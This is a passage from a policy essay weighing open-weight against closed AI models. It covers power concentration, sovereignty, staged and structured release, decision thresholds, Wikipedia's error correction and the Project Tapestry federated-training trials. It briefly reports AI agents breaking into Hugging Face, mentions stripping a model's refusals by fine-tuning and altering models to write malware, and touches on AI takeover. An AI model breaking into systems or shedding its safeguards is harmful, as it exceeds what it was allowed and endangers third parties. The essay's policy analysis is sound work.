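Ostrom's work gives less support to unrestricted downloads than the word "commons" suggests, because the members of a real commons could turn away people they didn't trust. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists essay *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (2026) argues against centralised AI, but it also rules out giving an unverified stranger capabilities that would materially help to make a pathogen.

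### Concentrated power

Many people want open models because they fear the power of a few companies, and this reason does not depend on AI resembling an encyclopedia. The most prominent statement of this view is an open letter. The copy on NVIDIA's website, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), is dated 24 July and has 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft and Andreessen's investment firm. Willison counted 235 signatories on 2 August in *Open letters about AI development* (2026), and Microsoft's page for the letter listed more than 270 by the next day.

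The signatories argue that if only a few companies offer advanced AI, each becomes a single point of failure, and customers can't easily leave. With open weights, a customer can keep its data in-house, adapt the model and move it to another supplier. The signatories ask the government to widen access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and tests, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models.

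The letter acknowledges that a developer loses control of weights once it publishes them, and responds by tying protections to "real and demonstrated harms". That makes sense for a harm like fraud, which starts small and gives people time to respond, but much less for a pandemic, because the first one could be a catastrophe. The letter doesn't specify a level of danger at which a developer should keep its weights private.

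Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, takes the dangers more seriously in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. He accepts that advanced AI could help people make biological weapons, but he objects to letting a few companies decide who can work on it. His example is an Anthropic policy that let the company silently worsen a model's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism. Konwinski complains that the company assumed the decision was its own to make.

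He rejects "openness at all costs" and proposes a research commons, where the best researchers from many institutions would share frontier-scale computers and models. This is closer to the commons Ostrom studied, since it would have members. He draws hope from the internet, whose designers kept its basic protocols open to all. But Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) argues that large companies then built a closed layer on top of them. The same could happen with open weights if a few firms controlled the computers and the apps.

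The Bulletin essay also replies to Khosla's argument about the race with China. It argues that the United States can beat China at the frontier but not at centralisation, which has no domestic downside for an authoritarian government. This is a good reason not to treat national security as an argument for monopoly, but it doesn't show that publishing weights is the right alternative.

Chatham House has published the stronger claim that only decentralised and democratic access can reduce the danger of concentrated power. This claim overlooks older remedies. Governments made railways carry everyone's goods on the same terms without making them give away the track. They could similarly require companies with closed models to serve all customers on equal terms.

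In a 2023 paper, Elizabeth Seger and her co-authors distinguished four things that people mean by democratising AI: letting more people use it, letting more people develop it, sharing the profits, and sharing the decisions about it. Publishing a model's weights does a lot for the first two aims but less for the others, and the company releasing the model has usually made that decision alone. Another of her papers, listed on GovAI's page *Elizabeth Seger*, looks at other ways of getting the benefits of open-sourcing highly capable models. Seger isn't against openness, and Demos, the British think tank where she directs digital policy, argues that Britain can't outspend America or China on AI but could gain by sharing models, data, computing power and safety tools, as Mozilla (2025) reports.

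### National independence

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic then disabled both models for every customer, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The government withdrew the order on 30 June, as Digital Policy Alert's *Directive to suspend access to Anthropic models Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) records. A hospital in Lyon that relied on Fable 5 would have needed a replacement for more than two weeks. If it had instead been running a downloaded model on its own machines, it could have kept using that model.

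This is probably the best evidence for the sovereignty argument, since it involved a real order from a friendly government. Ukraine has already chosen Google's open-weight Gemma as the basis for its national model, according to a Ukrainian contribution to a Tony Blair Institute report. IE University's *AI of the People, by the People, and for the People* reports that Spain is building ALIA, a public, open and multilingual system.

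A country that downloads a model may still depend on foreigners for the chips to run it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a study that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered chips suited to AI. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's computing power in large AI clusters. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, concludes that most poorer countries can't train their own models, so smaller open-weight models are among their few routes to independence.

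The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* warns that Europe could swap one dependency for another, since the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. The two dependencies aren't equal, because Beijing can't disable a model already downloaded to a server in Warsaw. But it could stop Chinese companies from publishing the next version, and a user can't easily check what the developer trained into the current one.

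Gomes also argues that restriction may push people towards less visible suppliers. He cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that staff were using prohibited AI tools. These examples show that people get around bans, but they don't measure what would happen if developers stopped publishing weights. A ban that some people evade can still stop others who aren't very determined.

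Gomes wants to make openness safer by building controls into chips, which would keep a signed record of large training runs. But he would also tie the most capable models to approved machines to prevent unauthorised copying, so those models would no longer be open-weight in the usual sense. His paper therefore makes a good case for open models only below the frontier.

### Outside scrutiny

LeCun thinks scientists who work in secret fool themselves. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation, he says he saw ideas in industrial laboratories rise through management and look amazing because nobody had challenged them. He grants that a company might hold back more research for safety or geopolitical reasons, but says secrecy slows it down.

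This is a strong argument for publishing methods and results, but a weaker one for publishing weights. Konwinski points out that aviation became safer because people could openly find and discuss mistakes, yet manufacturers didn't have to give everyone an aeroplane. Publishing weights does also let researchers run any experiment they like without asking the developer. A closed company can give researchers access, but it normally chooses them and sets the terms.

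### A model can act

An encyclopedia only provides information, but a model can also write a program, run it, look at the result and try again. Digital Watch's *Fireside Conversation* (2026) reports that in February 2026 LeCun was still describing language models as mainly a way of retrieving information and a successor to the printing press. Five months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Comparing models that can do this with a book leaves out their ability to act, which is what worries people most.

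Stasenko accepts that AI is moving from answering questions to running a company's purchasing, logistics and legal compliance, but she thinks this makes openness more important. She argues that no firm should run its core operations through a supplier that can read its data and also serves its competitors. This is a fair reply, but it means that the harms from misuse and dependence both grow as models become more capable. It gives no reason to think that the harm from dependence grows faster.

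### Downloading is not participating

A reader who edits Wikipedia changes the article for everyone, but someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model changes only their own copy. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) explains this by comparison with open-source software, where programmers can send corrections back to the main project. This process hardly works with weights, because outsiders can't predict how a change would affect the rest of the model. The paper also argues that outsiders can't take a model in a truly new direction without the training data, so even a brilliant engineer couldn't have used Llama 2 to build the next leading model.

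A company with enough chips can continue training a model from its published weights on a great deal of new data, and the result may be much better at some tasks. By 2025 Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, many of them adapted from others. But these improvements are rarely added to the original model. Open weights are more like permission to photocopy the encyclopedia and write in the margins. That isn't what LeCun promised, but it may be very useful for a small language community.

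### Who profits from openness

Like Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and Google signed the July letter and gain when models are free, because customers then have more money left to rent computers from them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used his first post on X to share the letter, as Fortune reported in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026). The letter doesn't oblige anyone to publish a model, so Google and OpenAI could sign it and keep their best models closed.

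In an abstract reposted on The Living Library, David Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argue that claims about "open" AI often distract from how concentrated the industry is. Even with open weights, the same large companies could remain in control and charge others to use the hardware.

Supporters of open weights reply that a customer who has the weights can at least switch to another cloud company if the first raises its prices, whereas only Anthropic can license Claude. But competition between hosts doesn't help much if they all buy from Nvidia, and a poor country may have no local host at all. To spread power, governments would therefore have to deal with chips and data centres as well as weights.

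## Positions between the two: staged, tiered and delayed release

Some researchers think neither comparison can settle whether to publish a particular model. They want the decision to depend on what the model can do, who is asking for it and how well defenders have prepared. A developer would release a model in steps, or only after it passed certain tests, or later than it could have. OpenAI ran the first well-known trial in 2019, with a model that was tiny by today's standards.

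### GPT-2 in four steps

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. Given a made-up headline, the model could write the rest of the news story, including fake quotations. OpenAI had trained four sizes of the model but at first published only the smallest, with 124 million weights. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explain that OpenAI feared people would use the larger ones to produce fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. OpenAI published a version with 355 million weights in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

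OpenAI used the time between GPT-2 releases to look for misuse, while four universities studied the model. Cornell, for example, tested how easily machine-written disinformation fools people, and the Middlebury Institute looked at what extremists could do with the model. OpenAI also watched online forums with a history of spreading disinformation. Some people there talked about misusing GPT-2, but they seemed to lack the skill to do much, and the talk had declined by mid-May. In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but admitted it could not know of every threat. Forum posts reveal little about what governments do, and OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with the model.

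Many researchers thought the caution was unnecessary. The day after the announcement, Howard's *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) reported that the reaction from academics who worked on language was mostly negative. They said the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it for publicity. An open letter in the online magazine The Gradient asked OpenAI to publish the model, and pointed out that society had coped with Photoshop because everyone knew about it. But MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported that some researchers called the February decision a smart precaution, while others dismissed it as a publicity stunt.

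Other people could also build OpenAI's model. A student in Munich made a copy but decided against publishing it after talking to other researchers. Students at Brown University published theirs in August, partly to show that it could be done, at a cost of roughly $50,000 in rented computing. OpenAI concluded in its report that secrecy no longer worked once it had described the model and released the smaller versions.

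The critics were probably right that the danger was overstated, since the full model has been public since November 2019 and the feared flood of misuse did not follow. But nobody could be sure of that in February, and researchers had to wait only nine months. Staged release depends on two conditions that may not hold for a stronger model. The smaller versions have to show roughly what the larger ones can do, and any misuse has to show up before the next release. A group quietly preparing a pathogen would not be noticed as quickly as spam.

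After the staged release of GPT-2, OpenAI offered GPT-3 in 2020 only through its own service, and it published no open language model until gpt-oss in August 2025. It tested gpt-oss for dangerous abilities and postponed it once, citing safety, before releasing it. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) notes that OpenAI approved the release partly because gpt-oss was weaker than its closed models, including GPT-5, which came out two days later. The company moved from publishing small versions of its best model early to publishing a separate, weaker model and keeping the best one closed.

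### Lending the tool and keeping the file

In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) calls the release of GPT-2 selective disclosure rather than an example of the approach he recommends, because OpenAI chose which files to give away but had no control over what people did with them. The smaller versions were worse at writing fake news, but also worse at everything else.

Shevlane's argument starts from the fact that a model is both information and a tool. The weights are a file that people can read and copy, but people can also run them on the right computer to write essays or sort messages. If a developer controls only the information, it has to decide how much to reveal. Shevlane thinks no amount is right, because users will either know too little to run the model or know enough to do anything they like with it. Microsoft researchers faced this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies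 were sometimes offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text, but anyone determined enough could find a substitute online.

Shevlane therefore wants developers to let people use a model without giving them its file, much as a keycard lets someone into only certain rooms of a building. This approach, which he calls structured access, needs two kinds of control.

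- Use controls govern who may use the model and for what. OpenAI allowed GPT-3 customers to extract keywords from a text, banned spam, and decided case by case about social media posts. It could change these rules as it learned more.
- Modification and reproduction controls stop users from getting round the first kind. The developer keeps the weights and training code private, and limits the number of requests so that nobody can train a copy on the answers.

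He also wants to recover some of what people lose when they can't download a model. A researcher could send the developer a program for studying the model's inner workings, and the developer would run it and send back the results. Customers could fine-tune a model on the developer's machines after the developer had checked the changes.

One objection to structured access is that it gives the developer a great deal of power. Shevlane replies that publishing a model doesn't share out that power either, because people who download it can use it as they like but get no say in how anyone else uses it. He also doubts that the weak would gain most from publication. Even if shops sell handcuffs to everyone, the police still make the arrests. These are good points, but the freedom to use a model as one likes matters too, as Anthropic's customers found when the company switched off two of its models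 in June 2026. Shevlane accepts that structured access needs outside rules, and suggests that governments could set standards for who gets which abilities.

Irene Solaiman, who led OpenAI's report on GPT-2 and later moved to Hugging Face, describes six levels of release in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), from least to most open: fully closed, staged, hosted on the developer's website, available through an API, downloadable, and fully open. Wider access helps outside auditors but weakens the developer's control, and she doesn't recommend one level for all systems.

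Staged release fits oddly in her list because it is a timetable, while the other five are kinds of access. A company can move through several of them in stages. Stability AI tried this in 2022 with its image generator Stable Diffusion, which it offered as a hosted service before publishing the weights. Somebody leaked the weights after 12 days. Staged release works only as long as the developer can keep the weights secure.

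Solaiman also found that between 2018 and 2022 developers tended to publish language models with fewer than six billion weights and keep stronger ones closed. That limit no longer holds, since anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has more than 400 times as many weights.

### Who has to prove what

Newer proposals set out when a developer should move from one level to the next. *Beyond the binary*, a report from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes that developers publish weights only when credible evidence shows they can reduce the risks enough, with stricter conditions for stronger models. The decision would also depend on circumstances, so a model too dangerous to publish this year might be safe to publish once defences have improved. In a later article, the think tank adds that some weights might in future go only to verified users for approved purposes.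 Recipients could pass the weights on, as happened with LLaMA, though Solaiman thinks such limits still create some obstacle.

An August 2025 article in AI Frontiers proposed the opposite rule. Under this rule, developers would be free to publish even frontier models unless a model poses an unacceptable risk that can't be reduced by cheaper measures, such as fixing software flaws and controlling the ingredients of weapons. Anyone who wants a restriction would need evidence that meets a minimum standard of confidence, and would have to weigh the danger against the benefits of openness. The article accepts that governments could, if necessary, require independent testing before release.

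Its case relied partly on the claim that the best models of the time gave bad actors only negligible advantages, which is now out of date for hacking. The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) describes serious cybersecurity risks from Anthropic's closed Mythos model and notes that open models have trailed the best closed models by only a few months. The rule itself can still apply, because under it governments should act when the evidence changes.

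A third proposal is to make release depend on a legally required safety test. MacCarthy (2026), in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, argues that the United States should handle the risk from Chinese models the same way as the risk from any others, through mandatory safety testing. An article in Tech Policy Press proposes outlawing open-weight models that fail such tests.

In his Astral Codex Ten post, Scott Alexander calls himself neutral on open weights and says that most AI safety organisations have quietly stayed neutral too. He thinks open weights have real value because only they let a person truly own an AI instead of using it on a company's terms. He also thinks their supporters are too strong and too sure of themselves for a campaign for a ban to succeed before anything has gone wrong.

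His neutrality depends on treating each danger separately. He wants people to prepare for an AI takeover in advance, but he doesn't think open weights make that danger much worse, because the best open model trails the closed frontier by about six months. If the closed models were safe by then, their developers could use the six months to warn people and prepare. For bioterrorism, he relies on Wikipedia's list of attacks by non-state groups, in which the median number of deaths is zero. He also expects AI to make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, which makes an early, small one more likely.

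The six months may be an overestimate, since Raschka's December comparison put the strongest open-weight model only about three months behind. A median of zero is also weak evidence about the worst case, which is the one people fear.

Like Alexander, The Wire China predicts that a disaster would provoke a backlash against open models in both the United States and China. But it concludes that the two governments should agree on rules now, so that open-weight AI never has its "Chernobyl Moment". People who care most about keeping models open arguably have the best reason to support such an agreement, since they would lose the most from a panicked ban.

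### One model under six rules

Suppose a company has trained a model that breaks into 40 of 100 well-defended test networks without human help. The best open-weight model so far breaks into 10. In biology, the new model explains textbooks well but gives beginners no measurable help in a laboratory. Testers can remove its refusals in a day. The numbers are invented, and the decisions below are one interpretation of how each rule would apply.

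| Rule | What would happen | Evidence that would decide it |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release, as with GPT-2 | The company publishes a smaller version, then larger ones months apart | Misuse after each step |
| Structured access (Shevlane) | The company keeps the weights, offers biology help to all customers and hacking help to security teams it has checked | What users do with the service |
| Tiers (Centre for Future Generations) | The company keeps the weights until defences improve | Tests without the refusals, and proof that defenders can cope |
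| Open by default (AI Frontiers) | The company probably publishes, after warning the government | Confident proof of a risk that cheaper measures can't reduce |
| Legal test (Tech Policy Press) | The government forbids publication if the model fails | The test result |
| Neutrality (Astral Codex Ten) | The company does as it likes, and safety campaigners save their effort | The first serious attack |

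Only structured access can separate the two abilities. A downloaded file contains both, so under the other rules the hacking result could keep a harmless biology tutor from the public. A smaller version wouldn't solve this, because it would probably also be worse at biology and at repairing software.

Keeping the model closed can also hinder defenders, as Hugging Face found in July when the guardrails on closed models got in the way of its investigation. A company under attack can't wait a week for account approval, so providers using structured access would have to approve security teams before they need it.

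The rules proposed by the Centre for Future Generations and AI Frontiers differ most when the evidence is poor. Suppose society would accept a 5% chance that publishing a model leads to a disastrous attack, but testers can only estimate the chance at between 1% and 20%. The Centre's rule would keep the weights private because nobody has shown that the chance is below 5%, while the AI Frontiers rule would allow publication because nobody has shown that it is above 5%. If better tests narrowed the range to between 1% and 3%, both rules would allow publication. If they narrowed it to between 10% and 20%, both would restrict the model, unless milder measures could reduce the danger. Better testing would therefore settle much of this disagreement, though people could still argue about the 5% threshold.

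If the model were strong in biology and weak at hacking, Alexander's position would be much harder to defend, because the first attack with an engineered virus might kill millions.

### Who sets the threshold

Somebody has to choose the 5%. An editorial in the Hindustan Times says the real question is who writes the rules and how those rules affect small companies and poorer countries, rather than whether access is open or closed.

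The Centre for Future Generations wants AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, to take the lead. It points to the British institute's "safety case", in which a developer makes a precise claim about a model's safety, gives the evidence and explains why it supports the claim. But the institutes have different priorities, and Singapore's focuses more on how people apply AI than on frontier dangers. Shevlane suggests a central host for many developers' models, where experts would decide who could use which abilities. This would help universities that can't afford to run such a service, but it would also concentrate the decisions in one place.

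Governments have so far given developers little guidance that they could apply to a particular model. An American executive order of 2 June 2026 set up what The Wire China describes as a voluntary system for evaluating high-risk frontier models before release. On 23 July the 21 members of APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum, backed open-source AI with "strong security assurance", according to The News International's *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC* (2026). The United States and China both signed, which is encouraging, but each can decide for itself what counts as strong assurance.

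The Wire China argues that open weights make an agreement easier to check, because researchers in any country can examine the same file and don't have to trust a rival's word. This is true once the file is public, but by then the release can't be reversed. To check a model in time, a Chinese company would have to let foreign testers examine it before publication, or an American company would have to let Chinese testers do so.

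A threshold also needs enforcement. In the Lawfare article *Where the Weight Lies*, Meyers, Tridgell and Sharma (2026) ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether anyone could carry it out, and what it would mean for digital sovereignty. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* similarly asks how a ban on Chinese models would apply to one that an American startup had improved, or to a modified copy on a server in Europe.

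The Tech Policy Press article answers that most people download weights from sites like Hugging Face, or run them on computers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which are subject to American law. Using the law this way would work fairly well for the largest models, but much less well for small ones or for copies on servers in China.

### When a rival releases first

In 2025 Anthropic judged that its closed model Opus 4 might give significant help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The Centre for Future Generations points out that by July an updated version of DeepSeek's open-weight R1 scored higher than Opus 4 on general tests of ability. These tests don't measure skill with weapons, so the scores don't prove that R1 was equally dangerous. But they show how one company's caution can lose much of its effect when another publishes the weights of a similar model.

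Rivals may also have good commercial reasons to publish. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, argues that Chinese companies give their models away to sell related products and make customers dependent. A voluntary delay by an American company would not change that strategy.

Suppose a rival in the invented example publishes a model that breaks into 38 of the 100 networks. The Centre for Future Generations judges a release under current conditions, so the company could now argue that its own weights would add little danger. The argument might well be correct for that model. But if every developer reasons this way, the least cautious one decides for all of them, which is the unilateralist's curse again. Mandatory testing would prevent this only if it covered the rival too.

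OpenAI faced a mild version of the problem in 2019. OpenAI's *GPT-2* (2019), the post that announced the full model, says larger language models had come out since August. By then the delay was useful mainly as practice for later releases, but the company kept to its timetable to give other developers an example of a complete staged release.

### Whether the delay ends

Solaiman found no standard length for a staged release. She says serious research on a model's social effects takes weeks or months, and sometimes years. In August 2019 OpenAI said it planned to publish the full GPT-2 in a few months, unless a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version changed its mind. People who wanted the model therefore knew roughly how long they would wait, and OpenAI released it as planned.

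The Centre for Future Generations ties release to a condition, whereas OpenAI set a date. For a model that is good at hacking, the condition might never be met, because attackers improve along with defenders. AI Frontiers worries about this. It thinks OpenAI and Meta have both settled into keeping their best models closed and publishing only weaker ones, which would leave everyone else permanently renting from a few companies. Shevlane proposes structured access as a lasting way to provide a model, so it needs no end date.

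The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* comes closest to proposing a timetable. The leading American AI companies want an exemption from competition law so that they can work together on security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models. In return, the institute would require them to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. Models found to be dangerous could stay closed, but companies could no longer delay publication indefinitely without giving a reason. The published models would have to compete with Chinese ones, be safe to release, and not threaten the companies' intellectual property. The institute thinks such models are possible but admits that the range is narrow.

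## Trust through open contribution: how Wikipedia works and whether a model can be built that way

Most of these proposals have somebody check a model before the public gets it. Wikipedia instead lets strangers rewrite articles, and readers usually see the new version before anyone has checked it. LeCun's case for open AI relies on this method having produced an encyclopedia people trust. Whether it could also work for a model, which is a file of numbers, depends on how Wikipedia earned that trust.

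### Checking first and checking afterwards

Before starting Wikipedia, Jimmy Wales and Larry Sanger launched Nupedia, a free online encyclopedia, in March 2000. Its editors normally needed a PhD, and each article had to pass through seven stages, including expert review, public review and two rounds of copy-editing. Nupedia finished about 20 articles in its first year and had only around two dozen when it closed in September 2003.

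Wikipedia began in January 2001 as a side project, a place to draft articles for Nupedia. Anyone could write there without approval. It had roughly 20,000 articles after a year, and the English edition now has more than seven million. Article counts don't measure quality, and many of the early articles were only a sentence or two long. But any visitor could improve a short, bad article, while an unfinished Nupedia article sat in a queue.

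Sanger came to think that Wikipedia gave experts too little respect. In March 2007 he opened Citizendium, which used the same kind of software but required real names and let experts settle disputes and approve finished articles. By late 2011 it had about 16,000 articles, of which experts had approved roughly 150. The rules may not be the only cause of these low numbers, since Citizendium had to recruit volunteers when Wikipedia already had well over a million articles in English. Still, this was the second time that expert approval had fallen far behind the writing.

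### What happens to a bad edit

Suppose someone edits Wikipedia's article on the Danube to say the river flows through Madrid. The software keeps the old version and adds the new one to a public list, with the time and the account that made the change. Anyone can compare the two versions and, with a few clicks, restore the old one, a step Wikipedians call reverting.

A program is often the first to catch vandalism on Wikipedia. On the English edition, a bot called ClueBot NG scores new edits by how much they resemble past vandalism and reverts the worst within seconds. Volunteers called patrollers watch a live feed of changes. People interested in rivers may also have the Danube article on their watchlist, which shows them every change to the articles they follow.

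If the vandal keeps going, editors leave warnings and then ask an administrator to block the account, usually for a short time at first. The English edition has roughly 800 administrators, volunteers whom other editors chose in a public discussion or a vote. They can also protect a page from editing, but they have no special right to decide what an article says. The mildest common form of protection shuts out accounts that are less than four days old or have made fewer than ten edits, and the strictest lets only administrators edit.

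When editors disagree in good faith, they argue on a discussion page attached to each article. Anyone who reverts the same page more than three times in 24 hours risks a block, and an elected committee handles the worst disputes about conduct. The most important rule is that readers must be able to check a claim in a published, reliable source. A professor who has studied the Danube for 30 years can't settle an argument by pointing to her expertise. She has to cite a source, so that readers without her training can check whether it supports her claim.

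This system has much in common with the villages Ostrom studied, including punishments that start small. Readers rely on an article's sources, and on the likelihood that somebody has looked at the page since it last changed, so they don't have to trust the writer.

### How well it works

In December 2005 the journal Nature compared the accuracy of Wikipedia and the Encyclopaedia Britannica. Its reporters sent experts pairs of articles on the same scientific topics, without saying which encyclopedia each came from, and got 42 usable reviews. The experts found four serious errors in each encyclopedia. They also found 162 smaller errors, omissions and misleading statements in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica, or about four per Wikipedia article and three per Britannica article.

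Britannica published a long rebuttal in March 2006 and asked for a retraction. It said that Nature had sent some reviewers only excerpts, or text stitched together from several Britannica articles, and had counted missing material as errors. It also said that Nature had accepted the reviewers' criticisms without checking them, and that a third more errors in Wikipedia was hardly a close result. Nature refused to retract, saying that it had treated both encyclopedias alike and that the reviewers did not know which one they were reading.

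Blind review addresses the complaint about careless reviewers well, because they would probably have been careless with both encyclopedias. It is less useful against the complaint about excerpts, which could make Britannica look worse than it was, so the real gap may have been larger than a third. The study covered only science, and both encyclopedias have changed a lot since 2005. But it showed that an encyclopedia without a gatekeeper could come fairly close in accuracy to one with paid editors, which few people would have expected when Wikipedia began.

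In a 2004 paper, Fernanda Viégas, Martin Wattenberg and Kushal Dave used Wikipedia's page histories to measure how quickly editors repaired damaged pages. When somebody deleted most of a page, the median time before another editor restored it was 2.8 minutes. The mean was 7.7 days, because a few deletions went unnoticed for a long time. On a page with 1,000 views a day, about two people would see damage that lasted 2.8 minutes, and 7,700 would see damage that lasted 7.7 days.

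Deleting a page is also the easiest kind of vandalism to notice. A plausible lie on a page that few people watch can survive all the checks described above. In May 2005 someone falsely wrote in the biography of the American journalist John Seigenthaler that people had once suspected him of involvement in the Kennedy assassinations, and the claim stayed up for about four months.

The checks also depend on constant work. In a 2013 paper, Stuart Geiger and Aaron Halfaker studied periods when the anti-vandalism bot ClueBot NG was down. People still removed the vandalism eventually, but the median time they took nearly doubled.

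### Reading, copying and editing

An encyclopedia can be open to readers without being open to writers. Denis Diderot's Encyclopédie, which appeared in France between 1751 and 1772, printed knowledge that craftsmen had kept to themselves. Diderot and his colleagues visited workshops, and the engravings show trades from pin-making to casting cannon. He expected people to object that a nation shouldn't reveal its inventions to its rivals, and he dismissed them as narrow-minded, so Khosla's argument is at least 250 years old. The royal council banned the first two volumes in 1752 and the crown withdrew the licence to publish in 1759, mainly because the work offended the church and threatened royal authority. The last ten volumes of text came out in 1765 under a false Swiss imprint. The suppression is therefore better evidence about the censorship of opinions than about the control of dangerous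 techniques. Diderot and well over a hundred invited contributors produced the book, and its readers had no part in writing it.

Openness can include three separate permissions. Open reading lets anyone use the work, open copying lets anyone copy it and change their own copy, and open editing lets anyone change the version everybody else uses.

| | Open reading | Open copying | Open editing |
|---|---|---|---|
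| Wikipedia | Yes | Yes, with credit and on the same licence terms | Yes, except on protected pages |
| Open-weight model | Yes, for anyone with the hardware or a hosting company | Yes, within the licence | No |
| Closed model | Partly, through the developer's service | No | No |

"Reading" only loosely describes what people do with a model, since they usually can't see what it learned from. Wikipedia's reputation comes mostly from the kind of openness in the last column, where an open-weight model is no more open than a closed one. LeCun agrees that this is a problem, writing of today's open-weight models on the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* page, "Most of the world downloads the result. Almost no one shapes the process."

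### Why nobody can revert a harmful variant

Reverting bad edits works on Wikipedia because nearly everyone reads the same copy. When an editor corrects the Danube article, the next visitor sees the correction without installing anything. Each person who downloads a model has a separate copy, so when someone trains away its refusals, nobody else can undo the change.

Wikipedia has this problem too, because it allows copying. In 2023 a former head of the Russian Wikimedia organisation started Ruwiki, which copied the Russian edition and rewrote articles, including those on the war in Ukraine, to suit the Russian government. Wikipedia's editors couldn't revert those changes. They could only keep their own version accurate and hope people still read it.

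Wikipedia's checks protect the people who use it. That is often enough for an encyclopedia, because false text does harm only when people read and believe it, and a copy with a bad reputation loses readers. But the worst fears about open weights concern harm to people who never use the model. If someone alters a model to write malware, one criminal can use it against thousands of people who have never heard of it.

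The comparison with Wikipedia works better for honest mistakes. If a downloaded model gives wrong advice about a medicine, a clinic can switch to a corrected version, and a public record of known faults would help it choose. But someone has to keep that record and make the corrections. Developers on Hugging Face tend to work hard on a model when it comes out and then move on to a newer one, so an old model may have no equivalent of a Wikipedia watchlist.

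### A shared model made from many contributions

Project Tapestry is the most direct attempt to give a model something like open editing. The AI Alliance, a nonprofit coalition with more than 200 member organisations, launched it in April 2026 with LeCun as chief science adviser. Partners will train one base model together, and each can adapt it into its own model.

Ordinary training gathers all the data in one place and runs on chips with extremely fast connections between them. Project Tapestry (2026) describes a different procedure for a few large institutions that can't or won't send their data abroad.

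1. A coordinator sends every partner the current base model.
2. Each partner trains the whole model on its own data, for hundreds or thousands of steps.
3. It sends back only the difference between its new weights and the old ones.
4. The coordinator combines the differences, adds the result to the base and sends out the new version.

In the simplest case, the coordinator averages the changes to each weight. Suppose one of the billions of weights starts at 0.50. Training in India raises it to 0.56 and training in Australia lowers it to 0.48. The average of these changes, +0.06 and −0.02, is +0.02, so the new weight is 0.52.

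Sending updates this rarely lets the partners use the ordinary internet. The project's designers also think it reveals less about the training data than sending an update at every step, because each update combines the effects of thousands of documents.

Yadav reports in *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* that merging eight large specialised models often produced a model that handled new tasks better than one trained on all the specialities together. Merging also worked better with larger models and stronger base models. But merging finished models once is easier than training a base model through hundreds of rounds between institutions with different data and equipment.

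### What happened in the first trials

The project completed its first milestone on 1 September 2026. Two trials used four sites in India, Australia and the United States without moving the training data. In one of them, BharatGen, India's government-backed AI programme, trained a model jointly with Monash University in Australia. When a partner lost its connection, the others carried on with the last update they had received.

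The AI Alliance acknowledged that halving the number of merges, with the total amount of training held constant, made the result about a third worse. This matters because training over long distances is practical only when merges are infrequent. The Indian site also had more computing and network capacity than the Australian one, so it finished its data first, took in only a couple of its partner's updates and gained little from them. A poorer country's contributions to a joint project with a richer one could easily have as little effect.

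The project also tried to adapt models to particular cultures. Further training on culturally specific text changed how a model answered surveys about values but didn't significantly change its behavior in open-ended use. A month later, the AI Alliance's press release *Project Tapestry expands sovereign artificial intelligence network to Vietnam and India* (2026) said that teams had "demonstrated cultural alignment", without mentioning this limit.

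An experiment from June shows how small these effects can be. In *Cultural-CPT validation harness + Egypt/Arabic pilot*, a contributor called jneums (2026) trained one copy of a small model on Arabic Wikipedia articles about subjects like religion, family and law, and another copy on Arabic articles about subjects like weather and sport. Both copies then answered questions adapted from the World Values Survey, an international poll. The experiment tested whether the first set of articles moved the model towards typical Egyptian answers, beyond any effect of training on more Arabic.

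It did, by an average of 0.051 points more than the second set, with a standard deviation of 0.017 across four different samples of articles. But the model moved towards Egypt by only 0.039 in total, less than the 0.05 the contributor had required in advance, so the experiment failed one of its four tests. The effect disappeared on a version of the model that its developer had already trained to follow instructions. Some earlier runs had seemed to succeed, but repeating them with different samples of articles showed that the successes were noise.

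Since September, the AI Alliance and Vietnam's government have agreed that they intend to collaborate on a Vietnamese model, and the Alliance has planned further work with India. The second milestone, due to run from September to November, was meant to involve more sites and try again on culture. At the end of November, the latest entries on the Alliance's blog included no results from it. The plan is to train a small base model from scratch by the end of 2026 and to attempt a frontier model in the summer of 2027 or later, if the project has enough computing power, data and money. So far the project has shown that institutions in different countries can run the procedure, but not that it can produce a leading model.

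### Reviewing numbers that nobody can read

A Wikipedia patroller can see that "Madrid" is wrong, but a Tapestry reviewer receives billions of numbers, such as +0.06 for one weight, and can't tell from them whether the partner has taught the model Hindi grammar or a lie about an election. The reviewer has to judge the contribution by adding it to a test copy of the model and seeing what the copy does.

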